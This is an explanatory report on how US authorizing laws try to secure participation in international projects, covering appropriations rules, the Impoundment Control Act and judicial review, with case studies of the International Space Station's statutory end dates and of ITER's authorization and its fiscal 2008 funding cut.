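# Embedding participation in international projects in authorizing legislation

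## What an authorizing law can require, and who can ignore it

Governments join international projects by signing agreements. Some also write their participation into domestic law to make it harder for later leaders to leave or stop paying. The United States usually does this through an authorizing law, a statute that creates or continues a programme and may set its goals, its end date and the funding its sponsors recommend. Legislatures have passed similar laws for a space station, a fusion reactor, health bodies, a military alliance and foreign aid.

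A large research facility can take a decade to build and then run for twenty years or more, while most of the governments paying for it face elections every four or five years. If one partner drops out halfway, the others must replace its money or hardware, or give up. Authorizing laws address this problem. In the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*, Congress described a commitment to exploration goals as essential for "long term focus and programmatic consistency".

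How much a statute helps depends on its wording and on who opposes the project. The opposition may come from a hostile executive, meaning a president or government that wants to leave, shrink or stop funding the project, or from hostile appropriators, meaning legislators who control annual spending and decline to fund it. In the American system either can stop a project, and a clause that restrains a president may not restrain appropriators.

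### From signature to payment

American participation in a joint project normally passes through five steps:

1. The executive branch negotiates an international agreement, which sets out what each partner will contribute.
2. Congress passes an authorizing law that lets or makes an agency do the work. Sometimes this comes before the agreement.
3. Congress passes an appropriation, a statute that lets the agency spend money, normally for one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30).
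4. The agency obligates the money, meaning that it legally commits the government to pay someone, for example by signing a contract.
5. The Treasury pays, sometimes years later.

Most of the trouble comes from the gap between the second and third steps. The 2010 NASA law lists $2,779,800,000 for the International Space Station in fiscal 2011, rising to $3,129,400,000 in 2013. But these sums are only "authorized to be appropriated", so NASA could not have signed any contracts based on the law alone.

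This two-step system comes from House and Senate rules, not from the Constitution. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces it to the 1830s, when policy disputes were delaying spending bills. The House adopted a rule in 1837 that appropriations must follow authorizing laws, and the Senate adopted a similar one in 1850. A member can object on the floor to an item that lacks authorization, and the presiding officer can strike it. The House can also waive the rule. If an unauthorized item becomes law, the appropriation is as valid as any other.

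A new appropriation is therefore enough legal basis for a programme to continue after its authorization lapses, unless Congress has shown that it wants the programme to end. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (August 2026), the Congressional Budget Office counted 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before the fiscal year began, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for 2026. Two statutes seem to require more than an appropriation. One calls for annual authorization of the Energy Department's appropriations, and the other for recent authorization of the State Department's. Saturno treats both as instructions from Congress to itself, which it can disregard in any later law.

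When the authorized and appropriated amounts differ, the appropriated amount controls. Congress may provide less than the authorized amount, or nothing, even where the authorizing law recommends "not less than" a certain figure. It may also provide more, subject to the same floor objection. An agency with no money for a project generally cannot keep it going by borrowing from its other accounts. Unless Congress explicitly denies the money, a shortfall does not repeal the agency's legal duty to run a programme, but that duty is little help to a foreign partner waiting for a component.

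Late spending bills add another uncertainty. By September 1, 2026, one month before fiscal 2027 began, Congress had finished none of its twelve annual spending bills, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith 2026). Instead it passed a stopgap through December 11 that held NASA at $24.4 billion, although the administration had requested $18.8 billion. Funding at the previous year's level protects a project in steady operation from a president who wants cuts, but it is much worse for a project under construction, whose costs are supposed to rise.

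### Treaties, executive agreements and agreements authorized by statute

Under international law, almost any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. All other binding agreements are executive agreements, which differ considerably in where their authority comes from.

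Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Franklin Roosevelt used one in 1933 to settle claims with the Soviet Union when the United States recognized its government. A president can make such an agreement quickly, and a successor can usually end it just as quickly, subject to any exit terms it contains. Others rest on a statute, which needs ordinary majorities in both houses and either authorizes the agreement in advance or approves it afterwards. The Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945 authorized the president to accept membership of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The act also restricts what the executive can do after joining, forbidding it to agree to a change in the American quota at the Fund unless Congress authorizes the change by law.

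All of these bind the United States internationally, but none releases money from the Treasury. Agreements on joint projects often make each partner's contribution subject to the availability of funds, in which case a failure to appropriate may not count as a breach. The form of the agreement does matter in Congress. Saturno notes that a ratified treaty can serve as the authorization that House and Senate rules require, whereas in the House an executive order cannot unless it derives from a statute. An agreement that rests on the president's authority alone probably works no better as an authorization than an executive order with no basis in statute. A later statute can override any of these agreements in domestic law, but the United States would still owe its partners what it had promised.

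An agreement backed by statute has a practical advantage over a treaty for a project that needs money every year, because the House, where spending bills customarily start, has voted for it.

### Seven forms of commitment

The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Its sample sentences are about an invented project, the International Deep Ocean Observatory, in which the Commerce Department operates an American segment.

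| Form | Sample sentence | What a hostile president could lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of policy | "It is the policy of the United States to support the Observatory." | Request no money, and leave under the agreement's exit terms. |
| Permission to take part | "The President may accept membership of the Observatory for the United States." | Decline to join, or join and later leave. |
| Order | "The Secretary of Commerce shall operate the United States segment of the Observatory." | Request no money and run the segment at the lowest level the words allow. Closing it while funds remain would break the law. |
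| End date | "The Secretary shall operate the United States segment through September 30, 2045." | The same until 2045, then stop without asking anyone. |
| Spending floor | "Of the amounts this Act appropriates for ocean research, the Secretary shall obligate not less than $300,000,000 for the Observatory by June 30, 2028." | Choose the contractors and terms, and spend nothing above the floor. The president could ask Congress to cancel the money but probably could not withhold it in the meantime. |
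| Mandatory appropriation | "On October 1, 2027, the Secretary of the Treasury shall transfer $1,500,000,000 to the Secretary of Commerce for the Observatory, without further appropriation, to remain available until expended." | Ask Congress to cancel the money, and withhold it for a limited period while Congress decides. |
| Limit on withdrawal | "The President shall not withdraw the United States from the Observatory agreement unless Congress approves the withdrawal by law." | Stay a member on paper, request no money and send nobody to meetings. The president might also claim a constitutional power to leave regardless. |

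The ranking is loose because the forms protect against different things, and a careful drafter would combine several. A limit on withdrawal comes last in the table but provides no money, so a country can remain a member of an organisation for years while its unpaid bills accumulate.

Policy statements need especially careful reading because they can use the same words as commands. The 2010 NASA law reaffirms a policy that the United States "shall maintain an uninterrupted capability" for human space flight. The Space Shuttle last flew in July 2011, and no American vehicle carried a crew to orbit again until May 2020. Congress had predicted this gap in the law's findings. The word "shall" has force when it directs a named official to do something that official can do, but here it expressed an aspiration for the whole country.

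A properly attached requirement has real force. *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) recounts how Congress considered replacing "may" with "shall" or "directed" when the Truman administration held back money for extra Air Force groups, and again when the Kennedy administration resisted a new bomber. Both disputes ended in a compromise before Congress needed the stronger wording. Under President Nixon, disputes over withheld money reached the courts. In 1973 a federal district court held that the housing secretary could not suspend housing programmes simply because the administration disagreed with them. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court examined the text of a water pollution law and found that it gave no general power to withhold the grants it provided.

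A spending floor binds an agency only if the law that sets it also supplies the funds. In an authorizing law, "not less than $300 million" is advice to appropriators. A binding floor may also protect the money from being withheld, because the Impoundment Control Act, which lets presidents withhold funds temporarily, does not override other laws that require their obligation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), courts have applied this exception to formula grants, and congressional auditors extend it to programmes in which the agency has no discretion over obligating the funds. A floor that names the recipient, the amount and the date seems close to that description, but the exception less clearly covers one that lets the agency pick recipients.

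A mandatory appropriation is the only form in the table that does not need appropriators' approval each year. A single paragraph in a later spending bill can still undo it, or any of the other six forms, because no Congress can bind the next one and the later of two conflicting statutes governs. In 2023, Congress cancelled some money that it had originally provided as mandatory spending. Mandatory funding still offers some protection because it continues unless opponents assemble a majority to stop it, whereas supporters would otherwise need to assemble a majority every year to renew it.

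### The Impoundment Control Act

Impoundment occurs when the executive refuses to spend, or delays spending, money that Congress has provided. Presidents have done it since Thomas Jefferson, who left $50,000 for gunboats unspent in 1803 because tension on the Mississippi had eased. Most cases were small and uncontroversial, but Nixon's were large, estimated at $10 billion to $18 billion, and targeted programmes he opposed. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

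The act recognises two ways to hold money back, and for either one the president must send Congress a "special message" giving the amount, the account and the reasons. One is a deferral, which delays spending. The U.S. Code, in *Title 2—The Congress*, defines deferral broadly enough to cover inaction that effectively prevents an obligation. It allows deferrals only to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another law specifically permits them. Disagreement with the programme is not a permitted ground. A deferral may not run past the end of the fiscal year in which the president proposes it.

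In a proposed rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money permanently, and policy disagreement is a permissible reason. The executive may withhold the funds for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling them within that period, the agency must make the money available again, and the president cannot propose the same funds for rescission a second time. The act also limits Senate debate on rescission bills, so they can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes. This puts at risk any project whose support depends on the sixty-vote threshold. The risk was mostly theoretical for decades, and a 2018 attempt failed in the Senate by 48 votes to 50. In July 2025, Congress enacted a rescission package under the act for the first time since 1992, cancelling $9 billion.

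The 45-day clock counts only days of "continuous session", so it stops when either chamber adjourns for more than three days. In recent years, though, both have held brief token sessions that keep it running. The more serious weakness is at the end of the fiscal year, because most annual appropriations expire on September 30 and agencies cannot use them for new commitments after that. If a president sends Congress a rescission message after about mid-August and withholds the money for the full 45 days, the money expires before the clock runs out, even though Congress has not cancelled it. Budget specialists call this a pocket rescission.

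The White House budget office has argued since at least 2018 that the act sets no limit on how late a message may come, and it cites earlier cases. The few such cases include $10 million that lapsed under President Ford in 1975 and $21 million under President Carter in 1977, though Congress later approved Carter's request. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, rejects the argument. It restated its position in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), a review of a message that President Trump sent on September 25, 2026. Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* that the message covered more than $800 million for domestic programmes and came with five days left in the fiscal year, when the House was out of session until after the November election. The administration had used the same method on foreign aid the year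 before.

The tactic does not work on money that never expires, so the words "to remain available until expended" in the sample mandatory appropriation matter nearly as much as the dollar figure.

GAO also enforces the act. It reviews every special message, reports withholdings that the president has failed to disclose, and corrects messages that label a rescission as a deferral. If an agency refuses to release the money, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may sue in the federal district court in Washington, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains. But the executive does not regard GAO's legal opinions as binding. The Comptroller General must also notify Congress and then wait 25 days of continuous session before suing, according to PolicyRisk's *Suits by Comptroller General*, so a suit over a message sent in late September would come too late. And the president nominates the Comptroller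 General, subject to Senate confirmation, after a congressional panel recommends candidates. Shortly before Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term ended in December 2025, budget experts quoted in Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* feared that his successor would be less willing to investigate.

GAO has gone to court under the act once, in 1975. Both sides dropped that case after the agency resumed using the funds.

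### Why courts often stay out

*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes appropriations law as "often exempt from judicial review". One reason is standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. Members of Congress who voted for a project usually fail this test. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six legislators lacked standing to challenge a law giving the president power to cancel individual spending items, because the injury they claimed, a loss of legislative power shared by all members, was too abstract.

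Even the Comptroller General may lack standing. A federal court dismissed a suit by the Comptroller General on that ground in 2002, although the suit concerned a different statute. President Reagan also argued in 1987 that the Comptroller General's power to sue over impoundments violated the separation of powers. A foreign partner has a real enough injury, but it may have no American statute to sue under, and project agreements tend to send disputes to consultation or arbitration. The remaining possible plaintiffs are the companies, universities and other organisations that expect to receive the money.

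Their position has weakened. In September 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, let the administration keep withholding $4 billion in foreign aid while litigation continued. The majority found that the government had made a sufficient showing that the Impoundment Control Act bars would-be recipients from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed to the opening section of the Impoundment Control Act, which disclaims any effect on the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that private parties and states had filed more than sixty suits against Nixon's impoundments and had often won.

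The dissent has the stronger textual argument, and the majority called its own view preliminary. But the majority also gave weight to the harm a spending order might do to the president's conduct of foreign affairs, an objection that would almost certainly apply to an international project but not to a domestic grant programme.

A case can also end because the facts change. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the administration's freeze on grants and loans because the budget office had already withdrawn the memorandum behind the freeze, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

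Disputes over leaving an agreement face a different obstacle, the doctrine that courts should leave some "political questions" to the elected branches. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, a group of legislators sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices considered the matter a political question. Justice Powell disagreed but voted to dismiss because Congress as a body had taken no position, so there was no conflict between it and the president for a court to resolve. There would be such a conflict if a president withdrew from an agreement despite a statute forbidding it.

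## The International Space Station: an end date moved by statute from 2020 to 2024 to 2030

Congress has kept an end date for the International Space Station in law since 2008. The station is a laboratory in low orbit that the United States runs with Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. Congress first set the date at 2020, then moved it to 2024 and later to September 30, 2030. In December 2026, a bill to extend it to 2032 was still pending.

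The station was less secure in 1993, when a House amendment to cancel it failed by one vote. The partners' agreement, signed in 1998, sets no end date, lets any partner leave on a year's notice, and makes each partner's contribution subject to its own budget process. The American commitment to operate the station until a particular year therefore rests on domestic law and presidential announcements.

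### What the laws require

The Bush administration's budgets funded the station only until about 2015. In 2008 Congress ordered the NASA Administrator to keep it usable through at least 2020, and to do nothing that would prevent its operation after 2015. The surviving part of this clause, in Title 51 of the U.S. Code, requires a facility "capable of potential United States utilization". NASA could arguably comply by maintaining a working station that nobody used.

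President Obama proposed in 2010 to keep operating the station until 2020 or later, and Congress added firmer language that October. Later laws have mostly changed the end date.

| Law | End date | Words that declare a policy | Words that direct the Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Authorization Act of 2010 | 2020 | The United States will "support full and complete utilization" | "shall take all actions necessary" for "safe and effective operation" of the American segment |
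| Commercial space launch law of 2015 | 2024 | Same words, new year | Same words, new year |
| NASA Transition Authorization Act of 2017 | Still 2024 | An "orderly transition" to commercial stations "may be necessary" | "shall develop a plan" for that transition and report every two years |
| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | September 30, 2030 | Same words as 2010, new date | Same words as 2010, new date, plus a safety assessment |

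The policy declaration is now in section 18351 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. It binds no particular official. The same section also directs NASA to look for ways to supply the station and reduce American costs, and to use it for exploration research "to the extent practicable", which leaves the agency a good deal of discretion.

The order to the Administrator, two sections later, is binding and has a date. NASA would break the law by closing the American segment before then while money remained. The order also requires "maximum utilization", but that term has no agreed measure, and the clause does not set a crew size or a number of flights. The word "safe" also gives NASA a lawful reason to stop if the structure deteriorates.

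Another order in the same 2010 law was more specific, which makes compliance easier to check. It directed the Administrator to fly one extra Space Shuttle mission to the station in fiscal 2011, no earlier than June 1 unless an emergency required it, after a review of how the crew would get home if the Shuttle were damaged. NASA flew the mission in July 2011.

Congress moved the end date to 2024 in *Public Law 114–90* (2015), a statute mainly about commercial launches. Most of its section on the station replaces "2020" with "2024". Ted Cruz of Texas sponsored the Senate version. The cosponsors included two Republicans and two Democrats, among them both senators from Florida, according to *Senate Passes Commercial Space Bill, Extends ISS to 2024*. NASA runs the station from Houston and launches its crews from Florida.

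The 2017 law left the station's end date unchanged and added a transition requirement, now section 50111(c) of Title 51. The Administrator must plan a gradual move from a station that NASA largely pays for to one where NASA is among many customers of private operators. The required reports cover the cost of running the station to 2024, 2028 and 2030, the partners' willingness to continue, and the cost of bringing it down. These planning and reporting duties do not oblige NASA to operate or close anything. Congress also stated in the 2017 law its concern that keeping the station to 2024 or 2028 would seriously delay crewed missions to Mars unless funding rose significantly. The notes to the U.S. Code reproduce that statement.

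By 2022 the station's condition had also become a concern. When Congress set the 2030 date in *Public Law 117–167* (2022), the CHIPS and Science Act, it gave NASA 180 days to send an outside safety panel an assessment of the cracks and air leaks in a tunnel on the Russian service module. NASA also had to report whether it could certify every American module to 2030 and which spare parts it had or needed.

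### The 2018 plan to stop paying

In February 2018 the Trump administration proposed ending direct federal funding for the station in 2025 and buying services in low Earth orbit from companies instead. It asked for $150 million in fiscal 2019 to help those companies develop replacements.

NASA could have followed the plan without breaking the law, which then required it to operate the station through September 30, 2024. That was the last day of fiscal 2024, and federal funding would have ended just after it. Congress had written "at least" 2024, but the White House treated that minimum as the end date.

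Cruz attacked the White House budget office over the proposal, and NASA's inspector general doubted that private operators could take over by 2025. Later that year Cruz joined two Democrats, Bill Nelson of Florida and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, in sponsoring the Space Frontier Act. It dealt mostly with rules for commercial launches and satellite imaging, but it would also have extended the station to 2030. The Senate passed it without objection on December 20, 2018. The House took it up the next day under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it failed 239 to 137. A House bill from Brian Babin, whose Texas district includes the Johnson Space Center, would also have extended the station to 2030, but it never reached the floor. Both bills died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

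The station's funding continued even though the White House wanted to end it, but the station's supporters did not get a new end date. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* puts station operations at $1,490 million in fiscal 2019 and $1,516 million in 2020, with another $1,896 million and $1,511 million in those years for crew and cargo flights.

Funding for the replacements was much smaller. Against the $150 million request, NASA received $40 million for commercial stations in fiscal 2019, then $15 million and $18 million in the next two years. Annual funding did not pass $100 million until fiscal 2022. Whatever the appropriators intended, the low funding made the existing station harder to close, because closing it without a successor would have left the United States with no permanent crew in orbit.

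Congress took four more years to extend the date. During that time, some NASA authorization bills passed one chamber but not the other, as SpaceNews noted in 2022. The extension became law as part of a $53 billion package for the semiconductor industry, and *President Biden signs CHIPS Act, approving International Space Station extension to 2030* (2022) describes the package's NASA title as the first such authorization to pass in five years. Nelson, by then NASA's Administrator, welcomed the result. The 2015 extension was also part of a broader bill, and an extension seems to pass most easily when it is attached to legislation that more members want.

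### The requests for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The next serious attempt to scale back the station came in 2025, and it also kept the statutory end date. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting station operations from $1,240.6 million in fiscal 2024 to $920.1 million, and crew and cargo from $1,635.5 million to $1,212.7 million, about 26% each. The administration wanted a smaller crew, fewer flights and less research. It projected operations funding of $920.1 million every year through fiscal 2030, which ends on the date in the law.

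The statute protected the station from closure much better than it protected the work done on board. If Congress had agreed to the cut, the Administrator would still have had to keep the American segment working, but "maximum utilization" could hardly have meant more than the remaining money allowed.

Congress rejected the cuts to NASA as a whole. It funds the station through a larger account, Space Operations, so the table gives totals for the agency and that account.

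| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 enacted | Fiscal 2027 request | Fiscal 2027 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $18.8 billion | $24.438 billion | $18.8 billion | $24.4 billion (House committee), $24.874 billion (Senate subcommittee) |
| Space Operations | $3.132 billion | $4.175 billion | $3.047 billion | No final figure |

Congress gave Space Operations about a third more than the president had requested for fiscal 2026. The enacted figure is derived from the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, which puts the 2027 request $1.128 billion below the enacted amount. The 2025 budget law separately provided $1.25 billion for the station.

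The administration tried again the following year, requesting the same total for NASA. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, calculated that this would be the agency's smallest inflation-adjusted budget in 66 years. The White House proposed cutting $1.1 billion from the station, nearly all of the reduction in Space Operations, and called some upkeep and flight spending "unnecessary given its looming retirement". It also said the cut would keep a controlled descent from orbit "on track for 2030".

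An end date written to protect a project can thus be used to justify winding it down early. Equipment with four years left needs fewer spares than equipment with ten, and researchers may be reluctant to start long experiments. The National Space Society, an advocacy group, argued that the cuts would undermine the transition to private stations and that crew and cargo flights should continue at the current rate or increase.

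Both chambers' appropriators again proposed far more than the request. The House committee approved its bill in May 2026 on a party-line vote, but Democrats objected mainly to the sections on the Commerce and Justice departments, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The Senate subcommittee published its figure in November.

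Neither bill had become law by early December, and Congress was preparing a second stopgap. The White House had asked for some exceptions to the stopgap's flat funding, including an extra $2 billion for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, as Smith reported in *What's Happening in Space Policy December 6-12, 2026* (2026). Crew rotations to the station continued. *What's Happening in Space Policy September 27-October 3, 2026* (2026) listed the launch of Crew-13 among that week's events.

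### How the partners chose their own dates

The American end date matters to the other governments because they owe much of their contribution in kind. Europe, for example, covered part of its share of the running costs by supplying cargo ships and later a propulsion module for NASA's Orion capsule. Such hardware takes years to build, so a partner needs to know well in advance whether the station will still exist when the hardware is ready. The table shows when each government committed itself.

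| American date | White House proposal | American law | Russia | Japan | Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | February 2010 | October 2010 | By September 2010 | By September 2010 | February 2012 | March 2011 |
| 2024 | January 2014 | November 2015 | February 2015 | December 2015 | April 2015 | December 2016 |
| 2030 | December 2021 | August 2022 | April 2023, to 2028 only | November 2022 | March 2023 | November 2022 |

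Every partner's decision to extend followed a White House proposal, but several came before the American law. Russia and Japan had already agreed to continue past the middle of the decade when Obama signed the 2010 act, and Russia and Canada accepted the 2024 end date months before Congress did. The timing of the later decisions partly reflects how each partner sets its budget. Europe, for instance, made its 2016 and 2022 commitments at meetings that the European Space Agency's ministers hold every few years to agree on spending.

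The laws probably still helped. A presidential announcement can lapse when the president who made it leaves office, and the 2030 commitment has outlasted the Biden administration that proposed it. But the timing gives little reason to think that partners were waiting for Congress.

Russia's decisions depended more on its relations with Washington and its slow progress on a station of its own. In May 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said Russia would not continue past 2020. Nine months later, the Russian space agency agreed to continue until 2024. In July 2022, two weeks before President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, the agency's new head, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave "after 2024". The following spring, Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

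This leaves about two years in which American law requires NASA to operate its segment but Russia has made no matching commitment. The two segments depend on each other, since the American side supplies much of the electricity and Russian engines and cargo ships have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station at its altitude. NASA has been testing American spacecraft to provide some of that thrust. Congress cannot require Russia to stay, though it can order the Administrator to prepare for a Russian departure.

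### The pending extension to 2032

Two NASA authorization bills were before Congress in 2026. The House science committee approved H.R. 7273 by a vote of 37 to 0 on February 4. The Senate commerce committee unanimously approved S. 933 on March 4. The approved version was very different from the fiscal 2025 bill that senators had introduced the previous year as *To authorize programs for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*.

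The Senate bill would require NASA to operate the station until 2032 and until at least one American commercial station can take over. *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026) reports that the bill would also require NASA to seek proposals for two such stations immediately. The bill's supporters want to avoid a gap in which only China would have crews in orbit.

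Tying the station's closure to a working replacement would be a larger change than the two extra years. The present law lets an administration plan to close the station in September 2030 whether or not a successor exists, while the Senate text would require a working successor first. Delays at a private company could then oblige NASA to keep an ageing, leaking structure in service, and the requirement to keep operating it might conflict with the requirement to operate it safely.

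The Senate committee had only advanced the bill, but several outlets reported the extension as if it were already law. Briefly's *NASA wants ISS extended to 2032 and a Moon base too* described the act as "reversing the previous 2030 retirement plan". Both chambers still had to pass the same text and the president had to sign it, and the two committees' versions differed significantly.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the full House or Senate had voted on either bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers in identical form expires with it. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress as a new bill, but the committees have to start over. The previous attempt, *To reauthorize the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2024), expired this way a few months after the House passed it and sent it to the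 Senate in September 2024.

The quickest remaining route was to attach the NASA text to a bill Congress had to finish in December, such as the stopgap or the annual defence bill. Otherwise, the legal date would remain September 30, 2030.

### Statute or support?

The statute has never faced a hard test. Congress extended the date almost five years before the 2020 deadline and two years before the 2024 one, so the station has never operated beyond its authorized life. Appropriators have never tried to cut off its funding while the order to operate it was in force, and no president has ordered NASA to close it early. This could mean that the law worked or that nobody had much reason to challenge it.

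The same two statutes offer the best comparison. In 2010 Congress required upgrades to NASA's large Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. The 2022 law directed that the Administrator "shall continue development" of the new upper stage those upgrades needed. Like the station clause, that order named an official and a piece of hardware. In early 2026 Administrator Jared Isaacman decided to end the upgrades, and NASA announced that it no longer planned to use the upper stage. The Senate committee that had largely written the 2010 requirement did not insist on it. The committee had mentioned the upgrades in an earlier draft of its new bill, but it left them out of the version it approved the day after NASA's announcement and asked for a briefing on making the rocket cheaper and simpler.

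The two orders were worded too similarly for the wording to explain much of the difference. Members of both parties supported the station, which provided jobs in Texas and Florida, had hardware from four partners attached to it, and had no replacement ready. Concern about China was another reason to keep it. By 2026 the rocket upgrades had lost the support of NASA's leadership and of the committee most likely to defend them.

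Wider support was therefore the main reason the station stayed in orbit. The statute probably helped too, though less, by making an early closure unlawful and giving budget officials a date to plan around. In 2018 and 2025, the White House wanted to spend less on the station but still planned to fund it through the last day the law required.

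## ITER: participation authorized in 2005, funded below the authorized level

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, existed only as a design when Congress set the terms for joining it in 2005, whereas the space station was already in orbit when Congress began setting its end dates. ITER's members are still building the reactor. It has needed many years of large appropriations before producing any science, and American law has done little to secure them.

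Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is meant to create a "burning plasma", a gas so hot that its own fusion reactions heat it more than outside equipment does. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. As host, the European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost. Each of the others owes about 9%, mostly as hardware built at home.

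### The fusion law of 1980

Congress had tried once before to put fusion on a timetable. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for a large engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration power plant around 2000. Congress found that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that the programme would need 25% more money in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983, and twice as much within seven years, before counting inflation. President Carter praised the bill as bipartisan in his *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980).

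The funding clause was much weaker than the goals. For fiscal 1981, it authorized whatever amount that year's separate authorization law might provide, and it gave no figure for later years. The 25% increases were not binding because they appeared among the findings.

Carter lost the presidential election four weeks after signing the act, and the Reagan administration set out to balance the budget. By April 1983 the programme was well behind, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). Fusion received $451.2 million of the $492.6 million envisaged in the act for fiscal 1982, and $466.1 million of the $615.8 million envisaged for 1983. The department had given up both machines and instead planned a single reactor of intermediate size, whose design would be chosen some time after 1988. A management plan due in January 1982 had still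 not reached Congress.

The act ordered the Energy Secretary to begin designing the test machine so that it would run by 1990. Like the later station clause, this order named an official, a piece of hardware and a date. But NASA could comply by continuing to operate the station it already had, whereas the Energy Department needed a rapidly growing budget to build a new machine. In 1995 Congress repealed the requirement to report on progress towards the act's goals, but the goals were still in the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code, decades after their deadlines.

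### The conditions in the 2005 law

The 1980 act had also required the department to study building a test machine with other countries. By 2005 the United States was negotiating to build one through ITER, which it had left in 1998 and rejoined in 2003. Under Section 972 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Fusion energy sciences program*, the Energy Secretary "may negotiate" an agreement, but the United States may take part "only in accordance with this subsection".

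Congress required any agreement to contain seven things. Three protected the federal budget: a clear definition of the American share of all costs, an exemption from cost overruns on components made in other member countries, and a description of how the members would eventually close the reactor. American manufacturers were to make a share of the high-technology components at least proportionate to the American contribution. American researchers were to have full access to the data and a fair share of the experiments. The United States was also to have a role in all collective decisions.

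Even a satisfactory agreement did not release construction money. The department first had to send Congress four documents and then wait.

| Document | Waiting period | What the condition protected |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiated agreement | 120 days | Congress's chance to object before the United States started building |
| A report on ITER's management, with a fixed dollar estimate of the American construction cost | 120 days | Taxpayers, from a badly run project or an open-ended bill |
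| A report on how to pay for ITER without reducing other programmes in the department's Office of Science | 60 days | Domestic fusion research and other sciences |
| A plan for American scientists' work at ITER | 60 days | The scientific return on the investment |

The periods could run at the same time, so the department could meet all four conditions in 120 days. It could also pay for design work in the meantime, because the law excluded design from its definition of "construction". Congress did not have to vote to approve the agreement, so members who objected would have to pass a new law or refuse the appropriation.

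The condition on other science programmes came out of a dispute over how to pay for ITER. According to Dawson in *ITER funding eliminated*, the department had proposed to fund it mainly by cutting other fusion work, against the repeated advice of its advisory committee. But the law required only a report on how to avoid such cuts, so an administration could submit the report and still propose them.

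The fixed dollar estimate was no stronger as a limit, because nothing in the section made it a ceiling. The department put the American contribution at $1.1 billion in 2005. By January 2008 its official range was $1.45 billion to $2.2 billion, and the current estimate is $6.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The exemption from other members' overruns gave limited protection, because the United States still had to pay for overruns on the hardware it was making itself.

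Section 972 also required the department to send Congress a plan for a burning plasma experiment in the United States if the Secretary concluded during the negotiations that ITER was unlikely to go ahead. This gave American negotiators an alternative to point to and domestic researchers some assurance that their field would not depend entirely on a foreign site.

All of these provisions protected the United States, and none protected ITER if the United States underfunded the project or withdrew. The section authorized no particular sum for construction and did not require the government to stay.

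### The fiscal 2008 appropriation

The members signed the ITER agreement on November 21, 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. The other six joined by treaty, but the United States used an executive agreement backed by statute. President Bush requested $160 million for the American contribution in fiscal 2008, and in June 2007 the House and Senate appropriations committees both approved the full request for fusion. The final spending law, passed that December, included no money for the contribution. According to the American Institute of Physics's *ITER* (2008), the accompanying statement also barred the Department of Energy from using money from other fusion work to replace it.

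There had been no campaign in Congress to leave the project. The White House and congressional Democrats were fighting over total spending, and negotiators made late cuts to reach the figure Bush demanded, according to Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown*. Even so, they chose to take the money from ITER. The rest of the fusion programme received $286.6 million against a request of $268 million, including about $10.7 million for research in support of ITER, according to *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007) by the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates.

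The Office of Science prepared a list for congressional staff of the consequences of the funding level, which AIP's *Impacts of FY 2008 Funding on DOE Office of Science Programs* includes. The first was that the United States "defaults on its commitments" under the ITER agreement, which had been in force for about two months. The office also expected to lose credibility as a research partner and to lay off up to 40 people at the American laboratories involved.

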